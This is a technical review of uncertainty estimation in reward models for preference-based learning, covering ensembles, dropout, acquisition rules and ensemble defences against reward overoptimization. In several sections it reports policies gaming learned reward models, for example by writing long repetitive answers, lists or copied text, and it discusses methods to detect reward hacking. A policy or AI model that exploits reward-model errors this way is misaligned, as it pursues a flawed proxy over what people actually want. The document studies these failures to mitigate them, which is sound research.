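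Using fewer labels would have saved little money in the Atari experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, worth $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computation for one run cost about $25. A selection rule that needed a third fewer labels would have saved $12. The savings would be larger for labels that require an expert or several minutes of reading.

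### Ensembles against dropout

Shin and colleagues compared ensembles and dropout most directly. Their system learns entirely from recorded behaviour. It picks pairs of recorded snippets to be labelled, trains a reward model on the labels, uses that model to score the whole recording, and then trains a policy on the scored data. The ensembles had seven networks, and the dropout version used 30 passes through one network. They tried each with two acquisition rules, the vote split and mutual information (which they call information gain).

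They first checked whether the reward mattered in the standard benchmark tasks, and in many it did not. On recordings of an expert policy for a one-legged hopping robot, a policy trained on the true reward scored 572, while one trained on a constant reward scored 617. The reason lies in the learning algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, which imitates each recorded action with a weight of

$$\exp\left(\frac{R-V}{\beta}\right)$$

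Here R is the total reward that followed the action, V is the expected total from that state, and β sets how strongly the difference between them affects the weight. If the reward is zero everywhere, every weight is 1 and the algorithm copies the recording. Copying works well when the recording comes from an expert, so good performance in that case is not evidence of a good reward model.

Shin and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on five tasks in which an uninformative reward clearly hurt. Two require pushing a ball through a maze, and the others involve a running robot (HalfCheetah), traffic at a motorway merge (Flow Merge) and a robot arm in a kitchen. In the table, 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is the score of random actions:

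| How pairs were chosen | Maze2D-Umaze | Maze2D-Medium | HalfCheetah | Flow Merge | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2 | 71.6 | 96.1 | 110.1 | 79.6 |
| Ensemble, vote split | 93.5 | 86.4 | 113.7 | 89.0 | 105.0 |
| Ensemble, information gain | 89.2 | 71.0 | 100.6 | 92.1 | 158.8 |
| Dropout, vote split | 88.0 | 52.6 | 84.4 | 86.2 | 48.5 |
| Dropout, information gain | 61.3 | 44.4 | 91.7 | 84.2 | 65.4 |

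With the vote split, the ensemble beat dropout on all five tasks and beat random choice on four. The exception was Flow Merge, where random choice won by 110.1 to 89.0, so the paper's discussion is wrong to say that ensemble disagreement outperformed random choice on all five. Dropout beat random choice only on the smaller maze.

HalfCheetah and Kitchen are weaker tests than they appear. On the table's scale, a policy trained on an uninformative reward already scores about 80 on HalfCheetah and 75 on Kitchen. On Kitchen, even a policy trained on the true reward has a raw score of only about 0.3, so a small change in behaviour produces a large change in the table.

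### What three runs can show

Each score is an average over only three training seeds, so one bad run can determine which method scores higher. In an appendix, Shin and colleagues also report a weighted average that gives the middle run full weight and the other two a quarter weight each. Under this weighting, the ensemble's lead over random choice on Maze2D-Medium shrinks from 14.8 points to 0.8 (91.4 against 90.6).

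If both averages describe the same three runs, one can calculate the middle run's score. On Maze2D-Medium it is 109.6 for random choice and 96.4 for ensemble disagreement. Random choice would then have had the better typical run but also one complete failure, which would explain the ensemble's lead in the table. However, the same calculation for the ensemble on Kitchen implies a run with a negative score, which is impossible there. Either the two sets of averages don't all come from the same runs or one of them contains an error, and the maze result is fragile in both cases.

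The ranking also changed with the algorithm that trained the policy. Shin and colleagues repeated the experiment with conservative Q-learning in place of advantage-weighted regression. On the smaller maze, dropout's vote split scored 102.3, random choice 87.0 and the ensemble's vote split 54.8. On the medium maze, random choice scored 41.1, the ensemble 33.1 and dropout 1.6. They conclude that dropout did better than ensembles with this algorithm and suggest that the choice of labels interacts with policy learning in complex ways.

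But their system finishes choosing comparisons and training the reward model before it starts to train the policy, so changing the policy algorithm can't affect how informative the chosen comparisons were. The reversal shows that the policy's score is a poor measure of the quality of an uncertainty estimate, at least with three runs.

### Accuracy on pairs that nobody labelled

A better measure is how often the trained reward model picks the right snippet in pairs outside its training data. The synthetic labels contain no noise, so every wrong answer is a mistake by the model. After ten rounds of labelling, Shin and colleagues found these accuracies:

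| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, vote split | Dropout, vote split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 86.7% | 91.6% | 89.3% |
| Maze2D-Medium | 68.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Hopper | 92.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 87.3% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| Flow Merge | 84.1% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Kitchen | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% |

Choosing comparisons by either kind of disagreement gave a more accurate reward model than choosing at random on all six tasks. Average accuracy was 91.2% with the ensemble, 90.9% with dropout and 86.1% with random choice. These accuracies are the study's best evidence that disagreement finds informative comparisons, and they give no reason to prefer ensembles to dropout. A more accurate reward model did not always lead to a better policy, however. On Flow Merge, disagreement gave a more accurate reward model than random choice but a worse policy. On Maze2D-Medium, dropout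 gave a slightly more accurate reward model than the ensemble, but its policy scored 34 points lower.

It may seem surprising that dropout did so well, since its variation need not shrink as the number of comparisons grows. But the vote split measures something slightly different from the size of that variation. Suppose the reward gap between two snippets has a mean of g over many dropout passes and a standard deviation of s, and is roughly normal. The share of passes that favour the first snippet is then

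$$q \approx \Phi(g/s)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 1, a gap of 0.2 gives a vote split of 0.24, and a gap of 2 gives 0.02. Even if s never changed, the rule would still pick pairs with small predicted gaps, much as an entropy rule does. With noise-free labels, those are often the pairs on which the model is most likely to be wrong. Dropout can therefore pass the test without measuring how much the model has learned.

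The benefit of choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement also depends on how many labels have already been collected. Shin and colleagues varied the number of random comparisons used to train HalfCheetah reward models before selection by disagreement began. Selection helped most after 50 random comparisons, and less after 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 comparisons are too few to make the ensemble's disagreement informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without further selection. A test that starts selection too early or too late can therefore miss a real benefit.

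In a small study with real people, the advantage disappeared. Six participants each labelled 100 pairs for the medium maze, and the system learned from 15 of them, chosen at random or by a rule. Averaged over participants, policies had raw scores of about 120 with random choice, 118 with the ensemble's vote split and 106 with dropout's, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pools, which leave a rule few pairs to choose from. That is plausible for 100 pairs, but with all 600 labels pooled, random choice and the ensemble still scored almost the same (122.5 and 122.6).

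### Rules that need no ensemble

Two studies from 2021 included the entropy rule, which makes their results easier to interpret. *PEBBLE* compared random choice, ensemble disagreement and entropy over ten runs each. Both uncertainty rules beat random choice on a four-legged walking robot called Quadruped, but neither did so on two simpler robots, Walker and Cheetah. The method trains three reward models but uses entropy by default.

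Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) repeated the Quadruped comparison with more rules in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences. Disagreement and entropy again performed best. A coverage rule slowed selection and did no better than random choice, which counts against the idea that any rule that selects varied comparisons would help. The test is limited, however, because the rule measured the distance between pairs directly on the robot's raw states, where two behaviours that look alike to a person may be far apart.

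One of the benchmark's simulated teachers labels two clips a tie when their true rewards are nearly equal. Both uncertainty rules led to more ties than the other rules but still produced better policies. A tie does carry information, because its loss is lowest when the model gives both clips the same reward. If the model had predicted a reward gap of 2, a tie would correct it substantially. Lee and colleagues take the result as a sign that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information.

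None of this evidence favours disagreement over entropy, and the consistency of the teachers would explain why the two perform alike. The scripted teacher in *PEBBLE* always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and four of the six teachers in *B-Pref* never answer at random. With such a teacher, a prediction near 50% almost always comes from the model's epistemic uncertainty or from two clips of nearly equal value, so an entropy rule finds epistemic uncertainty about as well as an ensemble does.

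Disagreement should have its main advantage over entropy on comparisons that divide people, such as those between summaries. The robot experiments hardly test this. They show that asking about uncertain predictions helps when the answers are reliable, which is weaker than showing that ensembles can separate ignorance from noise.

Lee and colleagues simulated less reliable teachers, including one that reverses 10% of its answers and one that chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Existing methods often performed poorly with both. They conclude overall that the effect of design choices, such as the acquisition rule, depends on the task.

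### Seeking out disagreement

An acquisition rule can only choose from behaviour that the policy has already produced. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use disagreement to change what the policy does. Their method, RUNE, pays the robot a bonus for visiting states on which the reward models disagree:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \bar r + \beta_t\,u, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t$$

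Here r̄ is the average reward over three models, u is the standard deviation of their rewards, and β_t sets the size of the bonus at training step t. The starting value β₀ is 0.05, and ρ is now the rate at which the bonus decays.

Suppose one action has an average predicted reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02 across the models, while another has an average of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.50. At the start of training, the bonus is 0.05 times the standard deviation, so the totals are 0.501 and 0.505 and training favours the second action. If a person later compares clips of that action, the models learn to predict its reward more consistently and the bonus shrinks. With a decay rate of 0.0001, the bonus's weight also halves about every 6,900 steps, even if the models learn nothing new.

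The bonus has the opposite sign from the penalty used to guard against overoptimization, but both can make sense. While people are still labelling, even a mistake in an uncertain state can be useful because it can lead to a correction. A penalty makes more sense once labelling has ended, when the reward in that state may be wrong and visiting it no longer leads to a correction.

Liang and colleagues tested the bonus on robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher and five runs per setting. The bonus raised the success rate from 80% to 100% on a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with 10,000 comparisons, and from 66% to 80% on a door-unlocking task, with 5,000. On a door-opening task, the reward models trained with the bonus were also closer to the true reward, by a measure that compares reward functions directly.

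The differences in success rates are weaker evidence than they appear. The baseline's standard deviation on the sweeping task was 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so one failed run could account for the whole improvement. On the door-unlocking task, the standard deviation was about 40 points both with and without the bonus.

Liang and colleagues also tried three bonuses that don't use reward models. One encouraged the robot to visit states far from those it had already visited. The others rewarded it for reaching states where a model of the robot's movements made large errors, or where several such models disagreed. All three sped up learning, though less than RUNE did. Part of RUNE's benefit therefore probably comes from exploring more, and only its advantage over the other bonuses is evidence that disagreement about rewards guides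 exploration better. The baseline already chose its comparisons by disagreement, so these experiments don't test whether choosing them that way helps.

### Why language models may differ

The reward networks in these robot studies are small (RUNE's have three layers of 256 units) and start from random weights, so the members of an ensemble can differ in everything they learn. Members of a language reward model ensemble usually share a pretrained model and its representation of text. If such an ensemble needs fewer labels, the saving could come more from that representation than from disagreement among the members.

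The Bayesian linear head shows this most clearly. Let d be the difference between the embeddings of two responses. In the simplified form that *RewardUQ* uses, the variance of the reward gap between them is

$$d^\top H^{-1} d, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top$$

where the sum runs over the comparisons people have already labelled. Their answers appear nowhere in the formula. If a developer always labels the pair with the highest variance, the entire sequence of pairs is fixed before anyone has given a single answer.

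Suppose λ = 1, and the developer is choosing between a pair with d = (2, 0) and one with d = (0, 1.5). Their variances are 4 and 2.25, so the developer labels the first pair. Whichever response the person preferred, the first entry of H then rises from 1 to 5, the variance for a pair with the same d falls from 4 to 0.8, and the developer labels the second pair next.

This rule is a coverage rule on the language model's embedding. It will work well if the embedding separates responses by qualities that matter to people, and badly if the largest differences in the embedding concern something like formatting. If such a rule reduces the number of labels needed, that is evidence that the embedding is useful, but not that reward models disagree where they are wrong. The variance in Young's formula for linear ensembles also measures coverage, because it depends only on the training inputs, the query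 and the scale of the starting weights. To show that disagreement itself helps, an experiment would have to compare it with a coverage rule on the same embedding.

The argument holds less strictly for ensembles of nonlinear heads or fully fine-tuned models, because their disagreement does depend on the answers. At the other extreme, the entropy rule depends entirely on the current predictions. Comparing all three rules using the same reward model would indicate how much of any benefit comes from covering the embedding and how much from what the models have learned.

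### Comparing the responses that might be best

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses an epistemic neural network, which takes a random input, called an index, along with the text. Each value of the index gives a different reward function, and the variation between these functions represents the uncertainty. The methods described earlier are special cases. The index picks a member in an ensemble and the units to turn off in Monte Carlo dropout.

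The choice of comparisons follows a rule called double Thompson sampling. For each prompt, it draws one reward function at random and takes the response that this function scores highest. It then draws other functions until one of them favours a different response, and asks for a comparison of the two. A small example with two reward functions shows how this differs from asking about the pair with the most disagreement:

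| Response | Reward from function 1 | Reward from function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | −2 | −6 |
| D | −6 | −2 |

The two functions' predictions differ most for C and D. One gives a 98% chance that people prefer C and the other gives 2%, a variance of 0.23. For A and B, the predictions are 73% and 27%, a variance of 0.05. A variance rule therefore selects C and D for labeling, although both are bad responses that no user would see under best-of-n sampling. Double Thompson sampling selects A and B, and the label helps determine which of them users get.

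*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* reports that this combination performed best of the methods tested and needed far fewer comparisons to reach high performance. It also finds that the uncertainty estimate and the rule for using it both matter. Gleave and Irving's version of Thompson sampling, which brought no significant gain, could choose only from existing pairs, so it could not pair two promising responses to the same prompt.

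Part of the advantage of double Thompson sampling may not depend on uncertainty. A developer with a single reward model could also avoid wasting labels on C and D by asking people to compare the two responses that the model scores highest for each prompt. Double Thompson sampling would have to outperform this simpler rule to provide evidence in favour of the uncertainty estimate.

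## Evidence from optimising against several reward models

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both favour responses that the reward model overrates. A developer with several reward models can combine their scores into one, hoping that a response overrated by one model will get lower scores from the others. To test this, researchers optimise against the combined score and measure the true quality of the results, usually with a gold reward model (a larger or better model that stands in for human judgement).

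An ensemble can beat a single reward model simply because averaging cancels errors that its members don't share, which requires no measure of disagreement. Penalising responses on which the members disagree may bring a further gain, and only this further gain is evidence that disagreement indicates errors. A rule that penalises disagreement should therefore have to beat the plain average, not just a single model.

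### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. If the K members give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the combined score is one of

$$\text{mean: } \bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k \qquad \text{worst case: } \min_k r_k \qquad \text{variance-penalised: } \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

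where λ sets the size of the penalty. Other researchers subtract a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance.

Suppose five reward models score three responses, and the true reward of response C is only 1:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 6, 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

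The mean ranks B above A, but both cautious rules rank A above B. The variance penalty does so only when λ exceeds 0.14. With λ = 0.1, B would still lead by 3.2 to 3.

The cautious rules are right to reject B if its score of 0 reflects a real flaw. If that score is wrong, B may be worth about 4.5, the average of the other four scores, and the cautious rules reject the better response. All three rules rank C first, as would any rule that returns the common score when the models agree, so none of them protects against an error that all the models share.

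### One formula for all three rules

The three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single formula. They treat the members' scores as a probability distribution p over the response's reward. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but pays a price of η for each unit of KL divergence between them. The combined score is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

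$$\min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\} = -\eta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{-r_k/\eta}\Big)$$

The adversary's best choice is to multiply the weight of each score by a factor proportional to $e^{-r_k/\eta}$, which shifts weight towards the low scores. If η is very large, any shift is too expensive and the result is the mean. As η approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If p is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance u², the formula becomes

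$$\mu - \frac{u^2}{2\eta}$$

This is the variance-penalised rule with λ = 1/(2η). Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same η as in the KL penalty that keeps the policy near its reference model, so that a developer does not have to choose λ separately. They do this for simplicity and acknowledge that the best values of η for the two penalties may differ.

For response B, the exact and Gaussian formulas give:

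| η | Exact formula | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −17.6 |

The last Gaussian value is far below the lowest of the models' five scores, so no reweighting of those scores could justify it. Hahami and colleagues warn about this.

The suggested default for λ looks much too large for typical KL weights. In the main reinforcement learning experiments of Coste and colleagues, the variance-penalised rule worked best with a KL weight of 0.01. The default λ would then be 50, but they used 0.5. At that KL weight, the exact formula with five members exceeds the lowest score by at most 0.016, so the default would amount to the worst-case rule.

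The derivation shows what each rule assumes, but not that developers should be cautious. If p is the correct posterior and the developer wants the highest expected reward, the mean is already the best score to use. For example, an even chance of 6 or 0 has the same expected reward as a certain 3. Hahami and colleagues use a Bayesian reading of the same training objective to derive a version with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises a response's score.

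Subtracting the variance makes sense if a developer particularly wants to avoid bad outcomes, or if the ensemble's mean is too high where its members disagree. Most experiments report the average gold reward, which doesn't measure risk. If subtracting the variance raises that average, the ensemble's mean probably overrates responses on which the members disagree.

### What averaging can do by itself

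How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the members' errors are correlated. By the formula given earlier for correlated errors, averaging K members whose errors have correlation ρ leaves a share of ρ + (1 − ρ)/K of a single model's error variance:

| Correlation between errors | 5 members | 20 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
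| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 80% |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from five members to twenty removes only another 7.5% of the original variance. Making the errors less correlated would help far more.

Afrin and Shihab work out what this means for best-of-n sampling. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt, the chosen response's score then exceeds its true quality by an expected amount of at most

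$$\sqrt{2v\ln n}$$

The expected loss in true quality, compared with the best of the n candidates, is at most twice that.

For a single model with v = 1 and n = 64, the bound on overstatement is 2.9. Averaging five models with a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 2.2. But the ensemble's bound returns to 2.9 at n = 1,024, so sixteen times as many candidates would cancel the reduction. These are upper limits, and actual overstatement can be much smaller.

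In practice, the errors of different reward models seem to be highly correlated. Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three model families and found that the combination reduced error about as much as 1.5 independent models would. With 32 candidates per prompt, the combined score overstated the quality of the chosen response by 0.80, compared with 1.19 for one of the models alone. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best candidate fell only from 1.80 to 1.62. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured error against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the four models.

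### Optimising against five models trained on noisy labels

The most optimistic results come from Coste and colleagues, who say they were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, and the reward models they tested had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which people disagree.

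Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data, including the reversed labels. They differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. The policy was a language model with 1.4 billion parameters.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero. The change in gold score as n grew is more informative. The score did not fall under the two cautious rules, but it eventually fell under the mean when the labels were noisy.

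Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Adding a small penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that the final quality was considerably lower.

Policies trained against a single reward model often wrote long, repetitive answers. One policy, asked for the closest airport to Seattle, named the right airport and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. More careful testing on ordinary comparisons would not have revealed which reward models were safe to optimise against. In one set of five reward models, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while some with lower losses did.

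Reversing labels at random favours ensembles in one respect. It doesn't bias reward models in any particular direction, so five models may make partly different errors in response. But human mistakes are often systematic, as when labellers favour copied opening sentences, and all five models would learn the same mistakes.

### How much of the gain the plain mean already provides

Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold model preferred the ensemble's result to a single reward model's result for the same prompt. A rate of 50% means no improvement. With noisy labels, the rates were:

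| Reward model size and method | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 44 million, best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 44 million, reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion, reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

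In best-of-n sampling, the plain mean provides most of the gain. For the 44-million-parameter models, the variance-penalised rule exceeds 50% by 8.2 points, and the plain mean accounts for 7.8 of them. For the largest models, it accounts for 22.3 of 23.8 points. These results would look much the same if disagreement contained no information.

Reinforcement learning gives better evidence that disagreement between reward models is useful. Averaging the models' scores brought almost no gain with the smallest reward models, and less than half the gain of the cautious rules with the largest. Averaging did better with the 44-million-parameter models, but only with a KL weight of 0.1, ten times what the cautious rules needed. The variance penalty may therefore work partly by keeping the policy near its starting point, which a stronger KL penalty can do without an ensemble. The published standard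 deviations, of about three points, measure variation between the five single models used for comparison, not how much the ensemble results would vary across newly trained ensembles.

The two optimisation methods may differ because only reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the reward models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With a variance penalty, it grew by about 20%. Optimising the mean leads the policy towards responses that the reward models score differently, as expected if some models score those responses too highly. However, any move away from the training data might raise the variance, even if the new responses were better.

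Eisenstein and colleagues ran a second test, using human comparisons instead of synthetic ones. They built ensembles of five T5 models. In some ensembles the models differ only in their fine-tuning seeds, and in others they also differ in their pretraining seeds. The study compared the mean, median, minimum, and mean minus one standard deviation of the models' scores. A larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, evaluated the results. The table lists how often it rated the response chosen from 64 candidates for summaries, or 32 for chat, above one from the policy before optimisation.

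| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus one SD | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean minus one SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.6% | 85.0% | 84.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
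| Chat, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.5% | 75.2% | 74.8% |
| Chat, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Chat, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Averaging beat a single model in every row. Subtracting the standard deviation improved on the mean in three of the twelve comparisons, by one percentage point at most, and made the result worse in the other nine. For the largest chat models, the subtraction removed about two thirds of the gain from averaging across fine-tuning seeds. Taking the minimum was generally no better.

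A penalty can do harm because five scores give only a rough estimate of the spread. Suppose the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same true spread for every response. Disagreement then contains no information, and subtracting one standard deviation only adds noise. The error variance of the combined score rises by 58%, from 0.20 to 0.32 times that of a single model. The penalty helps only if real differences in spread between responses are large enough to outweigh this added noise.

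The null result is not conclusive, because Eisenstein and colleagues tried only one multiplier. Ordinary training does nothing to put disagreement on the right scale, so a smaller or larger multiplier might have worked better.

Afrin and Shihab tuned the penalty on separate data and still found no clear advantage. They used five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems with known answers. At least one attempt was correct on 44 problems. The mean chose a correct attempt on 12 of them, and the minimum and the variance penalty each chose one on 13. The single reward model that had looked best on other problems chose a correct attempt on 9. The test is small and the generator was weak, with only 3% of its attempts correct, so a difference of one problem can't show which rule is better.

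### Studies that use the variance in other ways

Some of the evidence for variance-aware training lacks a comparison that would separate good uncertainty estimates from general caution. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, start from the widely varying scores of the ten identically trained reward models mentioned earlier. They don't subtract the variance from the reward but use it to weight the KL penalty, so that the policy can move far from the reference model only where the reward models agree. If u² is the variance for a response, training limits the average of

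$$u^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

They state that the best policy multiplies the reference probability by an exponential of the ratio of reward to variance, and compare this ratio to the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh returns against risk. The formula can't be right as printed. Adding 10 to every reward would raise every policy's expected reward by 10 and so leave the best policy unchanged, but under the formula it would shift probability toward the responses with the smallest variance. The correct solution subtracts a constant from the reward before dividing by the variance.

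In simulations, the method helped substantially only when variances differed a lot between responses. With 1,000 possible responses and variances between 3 and 100, the standard deviation of a policy's true reward fell from 0.13 to 0.04, while its average hardly changed. With variances between 70 and 100, the standard deviation fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. These simulations used the exact variances, which a real ensemble has to estimate.

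A later experiment in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* used an ensemble of ten reward models to train GPT-2, a small language model. The researchers trained 80 policies by ordinary reinforcement learning and 80 with the variance-weighted penalty, then judged them all with a larger reward model. The average rewards were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.31 and 0.34, but 29% of the ordinary policies did worse than the reference model, compared with 5% of those trained with the penalty.

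The reduction in risk is real, but it may come from a stronger KL penalty rather than from identifying where the reward models are unreliable. In the algorithm as printed, the ordinary method has a KL weight of 1 and the variance-aware method has a weight equal to the variance. The variances reported for these ten reward models ranged from 3 to 14, so the variance-aware policies would have had a much stronger penalty overall. A fair comparison would give the ordinary method a constant weight equal to the average variance. The supporting theorem has the same limitation, because it compares the ordinary policy with one that must stay at least as close to the reference model, and usually closer.

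Zhai and colleagues' method, UP-RLHF, penalizes the reward during reinforcement learning by a multiple of the standard deviation of the rewards from its LoRA adapters. They report that this penalty was pivotal in limiting overoptimization. But their training barely constrains how far apart the adapters' rewards are, as described earlier, so a benefit from the penalty would not show that their spread matches that of a posterior.

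A developer can also use uncertainty to evaluate a finished policy. Brown and colleagues did this on Atari games with Bayesian REX, which samples reward functions by sampling the weights of a network's last layer. They computed a policy's return under each sampled function and took a low percentile of these returns as a cautious estimate. They report that such estimates can rank policies by risk and help detect reward hacking.

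Judging a whole policy is less pessimistic than penalising each response. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. One reward function scores them 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. The worst-case rule takes the minimum score for each response, so the average is 0, but the policy's average reward is 2 under both functions. The worst-case average can be lower than the average under any single reward function because it combines the lowest scores from different functions.

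### Members that differ in pretraining

Averaging accounts for most of the gains, so making the members' errors less correlated should increase them further, and the T5 experiments support this. Averaging five models that share their pretraining raised the win rate over a single model by 1.9 points on average across the six rows of the earlier table. Averaging five separately pretrained models instead raised it by another 2.0 points.

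Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how well reward models can detect one another's errors. They let one model choose the best of 64 summaries and asked others to score its choice. For models with 3 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Who scored the chosen summary | One candidate | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 |
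| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 |

The choosing model overrated its choices by 0.53 when measured against models with different pretraining, but by only 0.25 when measured against models that shared its pretraining. At the two smaller sizes, the second figure was less than a third of the first. This supports the hypothesis that a shared pretrained model limits an ensemble's diversity, and does so more directly than the experiments that led Gleave and Irving to propose it. The real overstatement is probably larger, because models with different pretraining still learn from the same human labels.

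The benefit of separate pretraining was greatest when the KL penalty was weak. The next table gives the evaluator's average score for chat policies trained with reinforcement learning against the smallest reward models:

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning seeds, mean minus one SD | 1.59 | 0.24 |
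| Pretraining seeds, mean | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining seeds, mean minus one SD | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Halving the KL weight made every policy worse, so none of the ensembles prevented overoptimization. Separate pretraining limited the damage far more than the choice of rule did. The penalty helped a little when the members shared their pretraining but did considerable harm when they didn't. With larger reward models, the scores mostly kept rising as the KL weight fell.

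That last result may be too favourable, because the evaluator was trained on the same data as the reward models and could share their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a prompted PaLM 2 model, not trained on the comparisons, as the evaluator, they found more overoptimization in reinforcement learning, but ensembles still did better than single models.

### Errors that every member shared

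Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the policies' writing that went far beyond anything in the human comparisons, and found five that ensembles failed to prevent. On the chat task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. On the summarisation task, the summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. A third task rewarded summaries for being consistent with a news article, and the policy learned to write very short summaries with few numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

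These habits correspond in practice to response C in the example. These tests used ensembles of separately pretrained models, the most diverse kind available, and averaging their scores still rewarded the habits.

The human labels explain some of the habits better than others. Labellers slightly favoured summaries that were longer and copied more, and optimisation turned this slight preference into a strong one. They showed no such preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The reward models must have come to give lists higher scores by extrapolating to answers unlike those in the comparisons.

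Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that every member rewarded these habits, but their evidence is weaker for lists. The share of lists reached about 50% with three of the five members, so the other two may have rewarded lists less. The analysis also used only the mean of the members' scores, and a more cautious rule might have limited this habit. On the news task, by contrast, outputs became shorter and less specific whichever member the policy was trained against, so penalising disagreement would be unlikely to help.

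The evidence suggests that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences between members change whether a response is judged good or bad. Far from the training data, the members may all extend the same trend. A model trained on summaries of 20 to 50 words may learn that longer ones are slightly better and give an even higher score to one of 100 words, and four other models trained on the same comparisons may do the same. Their scores would then rise together as the policy moves further from the training data, and their disagreement would increase too little to stop it.
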